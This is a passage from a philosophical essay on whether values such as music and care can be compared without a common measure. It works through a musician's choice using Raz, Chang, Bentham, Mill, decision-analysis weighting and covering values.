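The argument for a common measure also needs its first premise, that a reasoned choice rests on a comparison. Joseph Raz rejects this premise. On his view, as Chang describes it, reason rules out some options and leaves a set of eligible ones. The will, our ability to choose and act intentionally, then selects from that set without any further reason. Comparison helps narrow the options but plays no part in the final selection. In the musician's case, reason would rule out D and E, and choosing A or B would be justified because reason permits both. Michael Stocker goes further and argues that a choice can be justified if it meets an absolute standard. It may be enough that the option is good, even if we can't compare it with the alternatives.

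Chang defends the premise by separating a reason from whatever gives the reason its force. In logic, we infer *q* from "*p*" and "if *p* then *q*". The rule of inference is not a further premise, but the premises support the conclusion only because of it. She thinks comparisons give reasons their force in a similar way. The fun of dinner out seems to justify going without any mention of the alternative, but it doesn't justify going if staying home to grade papers would be much more fun. Similarly, a promise to attend a friend's wedding doesn't justify going if you also promised to attend an uncle's funeral and attending the funeral would better fulfil your duty.

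These examples show that a reason can fail to justify a choice when another option is better, but not that it fails when neither option is better. "I could study with the best teachers in Europe" would not justify choosing A if B were better overall, but Chang's examples give the musician no cause to withdraw that reason if B is not better. Raz can therefore say that a justified choice must not be worse than any available alternative, which is a weaker condition than being better or equal.

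Chang replies that even eligibility justifies choosing an option only if that option is as eligible as the others, and that this is a comparison. But it is a very minimal one, in the way that two candidates who have both passed an exam are equally qualified to practise, whatever their marks. If the first premise requires only this, the musician can satisfy it without deciding how music compares with care.

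She also warns against the common practice of avoiding difficult comparisons by changing the question. The judge of the piano competition, for example, might award the prize for delightful phrasing instead of musical talent. That choice may be justified, but only as an answer to the new question. If the musician chose A because the conservatoire's forms were due first, that would settle the matter, but not for a reason related to music or care.

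Boot thinks Raz and Chang both underestimate the problem. He imagines a budget that can pay to treat only 500 of 1,000 patients. Half the patients have a serious form of a disease, and treatment would give each of them one quality-adjusted life year, a year of life weighted by the person's health. The other half have a milder form, and each would gain two. Treating the milder cases would produce 1,000 of these years instead of 500, but the serious cases need treatment more. Quality-adjusted life years measure benefit, not need, so we can't use them to work out how much extra benefit would make up for passing over those in greater need. Boot concludes that the choice in such cases can't be fully and impartially justified.

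His conclusion matters most to people who have to justify a decision to those who lose by it. A patient the hospital turns away can reasonably object to being told that either choice was permissible. The musician mostly has to answer for their own life, although the parent also has a stake in the decision and might feel much as the patient does.

### Swapping into a loss

Another of Chang's objections to Raz concerns a series of choices. Suppose someone swaps a cup of hot tea for a coffee that is neither better nor worse than the tea, nor equally good, and then swaps the coffee for lukewarm tea, which is also unranked against it. If reason permits a free choice between unranked options, it permits both swaps, which together replace hot tea with lukewarm tea. Chang calls such an agent a "merit pump", by analogy with the "money pump", where someone with cyclical preferences can lose money through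 a series of trades.

The musician could lose the travel grant in the same way, by swapping A+ for B and then B for A. Neither swap is for something worse, yet A+ dominates A. If each new offer is slightly worse than the offer two before it, the musician could keep swapping and end up with something hardly better than D.

Chang uses the argument to challenge anyone who thinks we can be justified in choosing between incomparable options. She thinks we can't, so on her view the first swap is already unjustified. But her belief in parity exposes her to the same problem. Suppose A+ is on a par with B, and B is on a par with A. If the musician may choose either of two options that are on a par, she can swap A+ for B and then B for A, and lose the grant just as before.

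Broome's account of vagueness suggests a different diagnosis. Any fixed rate gives a complete ranking of the options with A+ above A, so at least one of the two swaps must be for the worse. At rates above nine the mistake is leaving A+ for B, at rates below 8.8 it is leaving B for A, and between those figures both swaps are mistakes. Making both swaps is therefore definitely wrong, even though neither is definitely wrong alone. This explains why the musician shouldn't make both swaps, but the musician can't work out from it which one to refuse.

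Nien-hê Hsieh has proposed that values can be "clumpy". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such values sort options into clumps, and we may then judge options equally good even if they had seemed to need a fourth relation. If A+, B and A all belong to one clump, the swaps involve no loss by that measure. But the parent would still get fewer visits, so anyone using Hsieh's proposal to answer the loss argument would have to explain why that doesn't matter.

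The musician can avoid the loss by thinking about plans as well as single choices. If the musician sees both offers coming, they can compare "keep A+" with "swap to B and then to A". The second plan ends with A, which is worse than A+, so the musician can reject it without any exchange rate. If the second offer comes as a surprise, the musician can follow a rule of never accepting an option that is worse than one already given up. The musician would then refuse A after giving up A+ for B. The market in *Why Not Subagents?* depends on its own past in a similar way.

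Chang asks for an account that is not ad hoc. This rule may look ad hoc because it tells a musician who has given up the grant to refuse A, but allows someone who never had the grant to accept it, even though both have the same two options. But refusing A doesn't leave the first musician worse off, since B is not worse than A. It also prevents a loss that the musician can recognise by looking at music and care separately. The loss argument is therefore a good reason to keep track of earlier choices, but it doesn't show that the musician needs a common unit.

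### Working out the trade-off

Raz's view leaves the musician free to choose A or B, but offers little help to someone who wants to think further before choosing. Other philosophers believe deliberation can continue, because deliberating means working out what the values require and how they trade off, rather than applying an existing exchange rate.

One way to do this is to specify the values more exactly. Richardson observes that if all values shared a measure, we would have little need to refine our conception of each one. Boot, discussing compromise, describes Richardson's approach as an "Aristotelian" search for "mutual fit" between opposing values. The musician might ask whether caring for the parent means constant presence, or company in the evenings and someone reliable at medical appointments. The musician might also ask whether music means a soloist's career or playing demanding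 pieces with other serious musicians.

Suppose the musician decides after much thought that the second description is truer in each case. The scores for C, part-time study with part-time care, then rise from 5 to 8 for music and from 50 to 70 for care, while the other scores stay the same. C now beats B at any rate above 3.75 and A at any rate below 30, so it wins throughout the musician's range of six to 14. This settles the choice, although the musician has still not fixed a rate within that range.

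The musician risks redefining the values to suit an option that is already tempting. Queloz reconstructs a dispute between Williams and the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin over a similar move in politics. Berlin had argued that liberty and equality conflict. Dworkin proposed to understand liberty as only the freedom that a government would be wrong to constrain. If we then define people's rights to liberty in terms of equality, the two values can't conflict. People may lose some freedom for the sake of equality, but this no longer counts as a loss of liberty. Williams doubted that we could remove the conflict this way, or that we should try.

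Dworkin answered that a pluralist must show why an understanding of a value that produces a conflict is the right one. That is fair, but an understanding that removes the conflict needs the same defense. The musician needs a reason to believe that caring for the parent means providing evening company, beyond its fitting a timetable. If the parent is lonely every afternoon, defining care as evening company will not change that.

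Elijah Millgram puts more weight on experience. According to Chang, he thinks a person can base a choice on what they learn from it incrementally. The musician could live at home for a month and take lessons nearby before trying to settle the trade-off. The parent may want less help than expected, or the musician may find a week without serious practice harder to bear than any amount of guilt. Such discoveries can change the scores and may also narrow the range of rates. If further experience convinced the musician that a point of music was worth at least ten points of care, A would beat B, and on the original scores it would also beat C.

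This would give the musician a usable exchange rate, or at least a limit on one, at the end of deliberation rather than the beginning. It is harder to say whether the experience creates the rate or reveals one that already existed. "Learning" suggests there was something to find out, and if so, a common measure may have existed before the musician knew of it. Chang would add that a choice based on experience still needs a comparison to justify it, because a lesson that favours A doesn't justify choosing A if everything the musician has learned favours B more strongly.

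Experience can also change the person who has it. After a year at home, the musician might care less about performing and regard this as a discovery about what matters, but the change might equally be the effect of a year without an orchestra. A year at the conservatoire could have the opposite effect, and each version of the musician could then cite experience in support of a different exchange rate.

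## Pleasure, money and utility as universal measures

A musician who had spent a year at home and one who had spent it at the conservatoire could settle their disagreement if both options contained some measurable quantity. Philosophers and economists have proposed pleasure, money and utility. Any of these could decide between the two options, but only if a musician can measure it in each option without first deciding which is better.

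### Pleasure

In Plato's *Protagoras* (Lamb's 1924 translation), Socrates discusses people who say they knew what was best but did something else because pleasure overcame them. He expects them to say that they call some pleasures bad because overindulgence later brings disease and poverty, which are painful. They call painful things such as surgery and military service good because these lead to health, safety or wealth, and so to pleasure. If pleasure is the only good, "pleasure overcame him" means "the good overcame him", which is an absurd explanation of why someone did evil. Socrates concludes that such people have misjudged amounts. Near pleasures look larger than distant ones, just as near objects do, and an art of measurement would correct the error.

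Socrates admits that his opponents could still escape his argument by naming a good other than pleasure, but he thinks they can't name one. The musician could name the parent's care. Suppose friends offered to send cheerful false reports from home so that the musician could study abroad without worry. A musician who still wanted the parent to be well looked after would value that care for more than the pleasure or relief it brings. Correcting for distance in time wouldn't help much, since the conservatoire and the parent's house are both available this autumn. The musician needs to know how to compare pleasures of different kinds, but Plato's Socrates postpones explaining what the measuring art is.

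In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Jeremy Bentham, the legal reformer who gave utilitarianism its name, described what we would measure in such an art. He held that the value of a pleasure to one person depends on its intensity, duration, certainty and how soon it will come. To judge an act, we also consider whether its pleasures are likely to lead to more pleasures or to pains, and how many people it affects. We then subtract the total pain from the total pleasure. Bentham didn't expect anyone to do this before every decision, but thought a decision would be more exact the closer it came to this procedure.

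Duration can be measured in hours and certainty as a probability, but intensity has no obvious unit. Bentham argued that people already use his method when they value land, because an estate is worth more if the owner will have it for longer, sooner or with greater certainty. He then conceded that buyers never consider the intensity of the pleasure the land will give, since that depends on how each owner uses it. Land prices therefore don't show how to measure intensity, which is the dimension the musician most needs to measure.

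Warke (2000), in *A Reconstruction of Classical Utilitarianism*, separates the "dose" of a pleasure, which is its duration discounted for delay and uncertainty, from how intensely a person responds to it. In his example, two friends can visit an exhibition of Robert Mapplethorpe's photographs or a smaller one of Ansel Adams's. The Mapplethorpe exhibition provides 12 units of visual pleasure and 6 of friendship, but also 8 units of pain at the impiety of some pictures. The Adams exhibition provides 6 units of each pleasure and no pain. Subtracting the pain gives a total of 10 for Mapplethorpe and 12 for Adams. But one friend, Geri, doesn't mind impiety, and her intensity weights are 0.2 for visual pleasure and 0.8 for friendship, so she gets 7.2 units from Mapplethorpe and 6 from Adams.

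We therefore can't use the doses to rank the exhibitions for Geri until we know her weights, which are exchange rates. Warke believes that people often can't state them precisely, and that Bentham knew this. According to *Bentham on Mensuration* (2013), Bentham wrote in his manuscripts that money divides into parts we can count, whereas pleasure does not. He also admitted that it is hard to equate the brief, sharp regret of losing a lottery with the long pleasure of hoping to win. Still, he couldn't believe that the regret was greater. He could rank the two without a unit, but only because he thought the difference was large.

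John Stuart Mill's view of pleasure is harder to fit on a single scale. In *Utilitarianism*, he argued that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. One pleasure is superior in quality to another if people who know both well would not give it up for any quantity of the other. Taken literally, this means that there is no finite exchange rate between the two. If music were superior to care in this sense, the musician would rank the options A, C, B, E, D. Any rate above ten care points per point of music gives the same order, so a single scale could still describe this choice. But at any such rate, a large enough amount of care would outweigh a point of music, which Mill's judges would deny.

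The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jeremy Bentham* (2015) reports the usual view that Mill's idea of higher pleasures undermined Bentham's method of adding pleasures up, but notes that recent commentators find Mill and Bentham closer. Warke takes Mill's "quality" to mean Bentham's intensity. On that reading, higher pleasures get larger weights, and we still need to know how large.

Mill's account of how we compare pleasures is more damaging to the idea that pleasure is an independent measure. He says the only test, even of quantity, is the judgement of people who have experienced both pleasures, and that the majority decides if they disagree. We then infer the amount of pleasure from their preferences. The musician might well learn from people who have both studied abroad and cared for a parent. But Mill asks such judges to ignore any feeling of moral obligation, which may be much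 of why the musician is thinking of going home.

### Money

Unlike pleasure, money has units. *Bentham on Mensuration* quotes a manuscript in which Bentham calls money the direct measure of the pleasure of receiving it, and the only measure available for other pleasures. We could try to measure each of the musician's options by willingness to pay, the most the musician would pay to have that option instead of carrying on as now (D).

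Suppose the musician has €20,000 in savings and needs at least €15,000 to live abroad. They can then pay at most €5,000 for the conservatoire place, however much they want it. Living with the parent costs almost nothing, so they might pay €12,000 for that. By this measure, living with the parent is worth more than twice as much as the conservatoire. If the musician inherited €200,000, they might pay €60,000 for the conservatoire and €40,000 to move in with the parent. The conservatoire would then come first, although neither music nor care would have become more important. The musician may have preferred the conservatoire even before the inheritance, as long as they could keep their savings.

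The value of something in money also depends on whether a person is paying to get it or being paid to give it up. A musician with €20,000 can't pay €50,000 for a conservatoire place, but might refuse €50,000 to give up a place they already have. Either the most they could pay or the least they would accept could be taken as the place's value in money.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Bentham with the idea that the more money a person already has, the less happiness each further sum adds, which economists now call diminishing marginal utility. For this reason, according to the entry, money can't directly measure utility. When Bentham needed an exchange rate between fines and prison time, he based it on the offender's average daily earnings. A day of freedom therefore converts into a larger fine for a well-paid offender than for a poorly paid one, even if both dislike prison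 equally.

People put prices on very different things, including pain in the experiments described in section 6. But Edmonds points out that we may use money for a transaction only because no other medium of exchange is available. He says marriage can have great financial consequences even if two people don't decide to marry by maximising a single quantity. The musician can find out the conservatoire's fees and the cost of a carer before deciding, but how much the musician should be willing to pay for each depends on how much music and care matter. A musician who can't decide between A and B will have the same trouble deciding which is worth more money.

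### Utility

Economists used to think of utility as something like pleasure. According to *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (Walasek and Brown, 2023), worries about measuring happiness led economists to redefine it as a quantity they infer from people's choices. On this view, one option has more utility than another because the agent prefers it, not the other way round.

The mathematics makes this clear. Bouyssou and Pirlot, in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, begin with the relation "at least as good as", written ≽, and two conditions on it:

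- Completeness: for any options *x* and *y*, either *x* ≽ *y* or *y* ≽ *x*, or both.
- Transitivity: if *x* ≽ *y* and *y* ≽ *z*, then *x* ≽ *z*.

A representation theorem shows when numbers can represent such a relation. If there are finitely many options, these two conditions are necessary and sufficient for there to be a function *V* such that *x* ≽ *y* exactly when *V*(*x*) ≥ *V*(*y*).

We can construct the function by assigning each option the number of options it is at least as good as, including itself. If the musician ranks the options A, B, C, E, D from best to worst, their numbers are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. If the musician instead prefers B to A, B gets 5 and A gets 4. The theorem shows that a function exists for each ranking, but not which ranking the musician should have.

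If the musician can't rank A and B, completeness fails and no such function exists. Any number we gave B would be higher than, lower than or equal to A's, so we would be adding a judgement the musician hasn't made. Warke complains that economists rarely question completeness, although people often dither. Walasek and Brown see completeness as the axiom through which economic models assume commensurability, but in the terms used here it assumes only that the options are comparable. Bouyssou and Pirlot stress that even when *V* exists, it is only an ordinal scale, so its numbers don't give an exchange rate between music and care.

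Getting a unit takes more comparisons. Bouyssou and Pirlot imagine someone on a desert island who compares five rods, singly and, in a few cases, in pairs laid end to end. Lengths of 14, 15, 20, 21 and 28 fit all the comparisons, and so do 14, 16, 17, 18 and 29. But the two sets give different results for a comparison the person hasn't made. The second and third rods together are as long as the first and fourth together in the first set, but longer in the second set, by 33 to 32.

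The musician is in much the same position. The judgements about the concert tour and the weekly lesson in section 3 fit a rate of seven care points per point of music, which puts B first, but they also fit a rate of 12, which puts A first. We can settle the matter for rods by copying a standard rod and counting how many copies match each length, but the musician has no such standard for worth. The remaining evidence must come from further judgements about how music and care trade off.

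### Asking for the weights

Decision analysis is a formal method for helping people with complex choices. Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, calls the measurement of preferences its weakest link when there are several objectives. The simplest model is a weighted sum. We rescale each value's scores to run from zero to one, multiply them by weights and add the results. In the musician's case,

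*u* = *k*ₘ × (music/10) + *k*꜀ × (care/100),

where the weights *k*ₘ and *k*꜀ are positive and add up to one.

Keeney refers readers to his book with Howard Raiffa for the method of finding the weights. In the standard version, the analyst asks the musician to imagine a life with no music and the full 100 points of care, and then asks how many care points they would give up to raise music from 0 to 10. If the answer is *g*, that life is as good as one with music at 10 and care at 100 − *g*, so *k*꜀ = *k*ₘ + *k*꜀ × (100 − *g*)/100. This simplifies to *k*ₘ/*k*꜀ = *g*/100.

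Section 3 left the musician with a range of six to 14 care points per point of music, or 60 to 140 care points for all ten points of music. The care scale has only 100 points, so for the upper end the analyst would instead ask how much music the musician would give up for full care.

| Care points worth giving up for full music | Weight on music | Weight on care | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C |
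|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 90 | 0.474 | 0.526 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 140 | 0.583 | 0.417 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

B wins below 90, A wins above 90, and they tie at 90. But B is the life with no music and 100 points of care, and giving up 90 of those points for full music turns it into A. So when the analyst asks whether the musician would give up 90 points, they are asking whether the musician prefers A to B. The weights don't help with this choice, because the musician can supply them only if they can already compare A and B.

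The analyst can avoid this circle by working out the rate from smaller trades, such as weekends for lessons. If the musician consistently accepts eight care points per point of music, the implied total is 80 and B wins, although nobody has asked about A and B directly. This is evidence for B only if the rate stays the same as the amounts grow. The musician might miss one weekend a month with the parent for a lesson but refuse to miss every weekend for a career, without being inconsistent.

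Asking how important each value is would be simpler, but it works less well. "Care is twice as important as music" has no definite meaning until we know how much of each is at stake. Suppose the parent were in better health, so that care varied between 90 and 100 across the options instead of between 0 and 100. Care's weight relative to music's should then fall to a tenth of what it was, because the best and worst options now differ by only ten points of care. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* describes two experiments that tested whether people adjust their weights in this way. When people rated importance directly, their weights didn't respond to the range as they should have.

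Keeney describes cases in which elicited weights worked reasonably well. In one, by Yntema and Klem, 20 US Air Force pilots judged the safety of landings that differed in cloud ceiling, visibility and remaining fuel. The researchers built a utility function for each pilot, compared its predictions with his choices in 40 pairs of landings, and found the results satisfactory. This is the kind of test Edmonds demands, because the function had to predict choices as well as fit the answers used to build it. But visibility and fuel are both means to safety, much as the chess indicators in section 1 serve a single end, so the study doesn't show that people can weigh music against care in the same way.

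### Why no weighted sum selects C

In the table, C always totals 0.50 and always loses. It would also lose under any other weights. If we plot the options with music on one axis and care on the other, the midpoint of the straight line from A to B has 5 for music and 55 for care. C has 5 and 50, so it lies just below the line. In any weighted sum, the midpoint's total is the average of A's and B's totals. C matches the midpoint on music but has less care, so its total is below that average whenever care has positive weight. At least one of A and B must therefore beat C.

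If C scored 56 on care instead of 50, it would lie above the line and win at rates between 8.8 and 9.2 care points per point of music. A small change to one score can therefore do more to make C win than any change to the weights.

We might reply that nobody has to use a weighted sum. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi offers an argument that we do. Harsanyi was concerned with groups of people, but we can treat the musician's values as the members of a group. The theorem then makes three assumptions:

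1. Each value ranks gambles by their expected score, which is the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities.
2. The musician's overall ranking also follows expected utility, so that there is an overall utility whose expected value ranks the gambles.
3. If two gambles are equally good for every value, they are equally good overall.

It follows that overall utility is a weighted sum of the values' scores, plus a constant. By the first and third assumptions, a gamble's overall utility depends only on its expected music and expected care. By the second, a coin toss between two gambles must have a utility halfway between theirs, and other odds must give the corresponding average. A function of music and care that always averages this way can't curve, so each point of music adds the same amount of utility whatever the starting scores, and so does each point of care. If we also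 assume that a gamble is better overall whenever it is better for one value and no worse for the other, both weights are positive, but the theorem doesn't determine their sizes.

The first assumption gives the scores a more exact meaning. If C scores 5 for music, then as far as music is concerned, C is as good as a coin toss between an option that scores 10 and one that scores 0. The musician in section 1 may not have meant the ratings this way.

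The third assumption is also open to doubt. Suppose one coin toss gives the musician either the best score on both music and care or the worst score on both. Another gives the best score on music and the worst on care, or the reverse. Each value has an even chance of its best and worst scores in both tosses, so the assumption requires the musician to be indifferent between them. But some people would prefer the second toss because it can't leave them with the worst score on both values. Others would prefer the first because it offers a chance of the best score on both.

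Keeney's multiplicative model allows for either preference. With two values, it adds a term for having them together:

*u* = *k*ₘ*u*ₘ + *k*꜀*u*꜀ + (1 − *k*ₘ − *k*꜀)*u*ₘ*u*꜀,

where *u*ₘ and *u*꜀ are the scores rescaled to run from zero to one. According to Keeney, utility must take this form or the additive one if the musician's preferences between gambles on music don't depend on the level of care, and the reverse also holds. If both weights are 0.3, the combination gets the remaining 0.4. C then totals 0.40, A 0.37 and B 0.30, so C wins.

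C can also win if the analyst rescales the ratings before adding them. Bouyssou and Pirlot note that in an additive model, the analyst constructs each value's scale so that the totals fit the preferences. In section 1, for example, C came first when the first five points of music were worth more care than the next five.

So a musician who judges C best may still have a common currency, as long as it isn't a weighted sum of the original scores. This also weakens a conclusion from section 3, which ruled out C by treating every constant rate as a way of making "better" precise. C is a candidate again if we allow rates that vary, or a bonus for having both values, but an analyst who offers the musician only a choice of weights has already excluded it.

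### What the question is good for

Decision analysts can accept all this and still defend asking for a rate. They can use it to check whether the musician's judgements are consistent, which is useful in practice. This doesn't require them to claim that music and care contain a common substance.

Suppose the musician turns down a concert tour that adds one point of music and takes away 12 points of care. A month later, the musician accepts a summer course that adds one point of music and takes away 13 points of care. Going on the tour and skipping the course would have given them just as much music and one more point of care, so their pair of decisions is dominated, however much music is worth. Applying the same rate to both offers would have avoided the loss, because turning down the tour implies a rate below 12 and accepting the course implies one above 13. There may have been a good reason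 for the difference. Perhaps the parent was ill at the time of the tour, but then the illness should have been included in the care scores.

That is a reason to use a consistent rate, but not any particular one. A musician who always gave up two care points for each music point gained would avoid this kind of loss, and so would one who always gave up 20.

Asking for a rate also shows when an exact answer is unnecessary. Keeney recommends sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst varies the weights and other figures to see whether the best option changes. In section 3, the conservatoire would beat B throughout the musician's range if its care score rose above 40. Finding out whether a good carer and regular flights home could raise the score that far may be more useful than trying to narrow the range. If they can't, the musician may have to leave the weights unresolved, which section 9 considers.

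Finally, the musician may learn something by choosing a number before seeing what it implies. If they say that full music is worth 95 care points, and then discover that this commits them to the conservatoire, they may be relieved or dismayed. Dismay gives them a reason to reconsider the number or their reluctance to leave. But if they said 95 only because they had already decided to go, the number just restates the decision.

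## A bridging concept: comparing options under a covering value

Pleasure, money and utility were each supposed to give the musician something to measure in both options. Chang requires only a covering value, the consideration with respect to which we compare them. She also argues that many choices have a covering value that includes the conflicting values as parts, even if nobody has a name for it. If she is right, the musician may be able to compare music and care even without an exchange rate between them.

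### Comparing with respect to something

One stick can be greater than another in length or mass, but it makes no sense to say it is simply greater. Chang thinks "better" works the same way. Philosophy may be better than pushpin, a children's game, as a source of understanding and worse as a way to relax, but it can't be simply better. Almost anything can serve as a covering value, from moral goodness to pleasing one's grandmother. Even apples and oranges, or chalk and cheese, can be compared under a covering value. Oranges are better than apples for preventing scurvy, and cheese is a better housewarming present than chalk.

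Most covering values have parts, which Chang calls contributory values. Philosophical talent, for example, includes originality, clarity and insight. Music and care can each be a covering value. A is better than B with respect to music but worse with respect to care. To compare A and B overall, the musician needs a covering value to which both music and care contribute.

Two options might have no covering value, which Chang distinguishes from their being incomparable. Her example is the samurai code of honour and the Protestant work ethic. Perhaps no covering value includes the intrinsic merits of both. Then there is no comparison to succeed or fail, just as we can't ask whether the number four is tastier than a dream. Or perhaps "goodness as a moral code" does include them, and the codes are incomparable only if no positive relation holds between them with respect to that value.

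A covering value also differs from a common currency, where having more is better. A person can be too friendly, so, as Chang points out, more friendliness isn't always better even with respect to friendliness. A covering value has to determine which option is better, not how much of some quantity each contains.

Some overall judgements don't need a covering value. For example, B is better than E because it dominates E. We can also stipulate a weighting. In *All Things Considered*, Chang (2004) imagines deciding that her ideal evening is one part higher learning to two parts puerile humour. Her claim that a covering value is needed concerns judgements that weigh the values against each other and could be mistaken.

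### The argument from easy cases

The comparison of Mozart with the bad painter Talentlessi in section 3 is one case of Chang's more general argument against the view that two options are incomparable whenever the values they serve are too diverse. She calls something a notable bearer of a value if it is an exceptionally fine example, and a nominal bearer if it is an exceptionally poor one. A notable bearer is always better than a nominal one with respect to that value.

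Talentlessi has the same contributory values as Michelangelo, such as technical skill, but only nominally. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, so the diversity of the values alone can't make Mozart incomparable with Michelangelo.

It is also not enough that each option is better in one respect, as A and B are. Chang compares commuting by train, which spares you the traffic, with commuting by car, which is more reliable. If the tracks are so bad that nobody knows when a train will arrive, the car is clearly more relaxing overall, even though the train still spares you the traffic.

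We can construct a similar case for the musician. A neighbour rings during practice to say that the parent has fallen. Going at once would do a great deal for care, while finishing the last ten minutes of scales would do very little for music. The musician should obviously go. We can turn this verdict into an argument for a bridge:

1. Taking both music and care into account, going to the parent is clearly better than finishing the scales.
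2. Music alone favours finishing the scales and care alone favours going, so neither ranking tells us how to combine the two.
3. Something must therefore determine how much each gain counts against the other.
4. What determines this is a more comprehensive value that has music and care as parts.

Opponents will mainly resist the last step. According to Section 3, care itself settles what to do in a similar emergency. Chang calls this the simple view and compares it with the way physical forces combine. Gravity and electromagnetism act together on an object without a third force that sets how much each one counts. Perhaps music and care also determine their own relative importance.

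Chang, in *Putting Together Morality and Well-Being*, replies that the same values can have different weights in different settings. Dee is a first-rate philosopher and a mediocre teacher, while Ee is a first-rate teacher and only an adequate philosopher. A research university would have more reason to appoint Dee, and a teaching college more reason to appoint Ee. The candidates are the same in both cases, so their philosophical talent and teaching ability can't determine the weights by themselves.

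A defender of the simple view could say that the values and the circumstances together fix the weights. Chang answers with a case in which the weights change while the values and the immediate circumstances stay the same. Suppose you could save someone very far away by making some sacrifice. The distance would normally make the duty to help weigh less against the sacrifice. But if what mattered was going beyond the call of duty, the distance would make helping count for more. This example is unconvincing because going beyond the call of duty looks like an additional value, which would mean that the two situations involve different values.

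She has a better argument against those who think a purpose or principle fixes the weights. Two members of an appointments committee can agree that their purpose is to get the best philosopher and still disagree about how much originality should count. If the purpose were just a list of weights, accepting it would mean accepting the weights, and the two members could not disagree about them. The purpose must therefore refer to something both members can be wrong about, such as philosophical talent.

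Chang admits that she can't say what gives philosophical talent its own structure. An opponent may then ask why we can't stop explaining one step earlier and accept as a basic fact that a parent's fall matters more than ten minutes of scales. She replies that this would leave us with far too many basic facts. The low price of a sandwich matters a certain amount if you have twenty dollars, a little less if you have thirty, and less still if you have fifty, and we would expect some general explanation of the pattern.

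That is a good reason to look for a general explanation, but a nameless value provides one only if we can say something about it beyond the verdicts it is supposed to explain. We can say a lot about philosophical talent, but much less about whatever covers music and care. The neighbour's call is therefore strong evidence that the musician can compare gains in music with gains in care, and weaker evidence that the comparison depends on a third value.

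### Is "a good life" more than a label?

"A good life" is the obvious name for a value that covers both music and care. A musician who chose the conservatoire could say that it made for a better life, and so could one who chose to move in with the parent. If "a better life" means only "whichever balance of music and care is better", then each musician is only repeating the verdict that their choice was better.

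Chang agrees that some phrases are empty in this way. She thinks "value" and "prudential value" group considerations of a certain kind without giving a way to rank them, just as the concept of colour gives no way to rank red above blue. Accomplishment may seem more important than pleasure for a person's well-being, but that ranking comes from a substantive idea of what makes a life go well. Someone whose idea of a good life is luxury and ease would put pleasure first.

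The musician could adopt such an idea. Perhaps a good life makes the most of a rare talent, which favours A. Or perhaps it is one of loyalty to the people who brought you up, which favours B. Either idea has enough content to support a verdict, but the musician now has to choose between them, which is much the same choice as before. So "a good life" seems either too empty to help or too one-sided to be a bridge.

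Chang responds that a covering value can have a structure without being just another name for one of its parts. She compares values to the pieces of a jigsaw puzzle. In some puzzles, a picture determines where the pieces go, and she thinks a comprehensive value, unlike an arbitrary list of weights, has a unity that relates its parts in a similar way.

We may recognise this unity without being able to describe it. In the 1950s, before anyone spoke of sexual harassment, two secretaries could have agreed that demanding sexual favours in exchange for keeping a job was worse than making a joke of predatory behaviour. Chang thinks they would already have been judging by a single disvalue whose parts included exploitation, condescension and disrespect. Similarly, Newton worked with the concept of a limit long before mathematicians could define it.

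The harassment example shows that a value can exist before it has a name. But we know this value had a unity because people later identified that unity, and we can't use hindsight to tell which of our current combinations will turn out to have one.

Chang's test for "Frankenstein" values, combinations that reflect no underlying value, is whether someone could be mistaken about how much each part counts. If you had to decide which is best overall, a corkscrew for its usefulness, an equation for its beauty or a plate of sea urchin sushi for its taste, you wouldn't know where to begin. If you said the equation's beauty counted ten times as much as the rest, you would only be making up a rule. But suppose someone says that poise in a swimsuit should count for 90 per cent in a beauty contest. If we think this person has made a mistake, and hasn't simply proposed different rules, then the contest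 reflects some underlying value, in this case a dated idea of femininity.

Music and care are a much more plausible pair to compare under a covering value than the corkscrew and the sushi. Someone who thought that ten minutes of scales outweighed a parent's fall would be making a mistake, not following a different convention. Some facts, such as the colour of the conservatoire's front door, are also clearly irrelevant to the musician's choice. So whatever value covers music and care seems to have some structure.

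The covering value may be too indeterminate to decide between A and B. Suppose the musician thinks a point of music is worth ten points of care, and a sibling thinks it is worth eight. The first rate favours A and the second favours B. To apply Chang's test, we have to ask whether one of them is mistaken, and nobody knows. Chang accepts that nameless values are often highly indeterminate, but points out that justice is too, and we don't conclude that justice doesn't exist. On her view, a case may have a covering value and still be hard because that value is indeterminate.

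Chang also doesn't claim that people must think about the covering value to choose well. The covering value determines whether a choice is right, but someone might reach the right choice by trusting an adviser. This makes her theory less useful as a method for choosing. The musician can believe that a nameless value ranks A and B without knowing which it ranks higher.

C, part-time study with part-time care, can still be the best option under this theory, though it never could be under a weighted sum of the original scores. Chang gives the example of an emergency doctor who could save lives for 20 hours a day but works 16 and takes time for good meals. The doctor hasn't misjudged the importance of a life, because a balance of values also matters. If balance matters in the musician's life too, C could be better than either extreme. But the musician would need a reason to think so other than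 wanting to avoid a painful choice.

### Covering values without a universal one

Walasek and Brown borrow the idea of a covering value for a theory of how people actually choose. They define it as a value that supplies a common currency in a particular context. The covering value people use may depend on their goals, motivations or current state, and there is no universal value above them all. In the 1870s, economists began explaining prices by utility instead of labour, but Walasek and Brown argue that this didn't solve the problem of comparing different kinds of usefulness.

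Their main example is a research-intensive university that must choose between two candidates for an assistant professorship. They measure research by the h-index, the largest number *h* such that a person has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. They measure teaching by student ratings out of ten.

| Candidate | h-index | Teaching rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 4 |
| 2 | 40 | 7 |

If only research matters, the university should appoint candidate 1, and if only teaching matters, candidate 2. But the university tells the selectors to consider both. Walasek and Brown suggest that there is no higher-level quantity, such as "academic quality", to which research and teaching both contribute. If they are right, there is no fact about whether candidate 1's 22-point advantage on the h-index outweighs a three-point disadvantage in teaching. Selectors who consider only these two candidates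 must then choose on research alone or teaching alone.

They do allow trade-offs within a single covering value. If being outgoing and being conscientious both help someone teach well, a large advantage in one can make up for a small disadvantage in the other. So two scores can offset each other only if they contribute to the same covering value.

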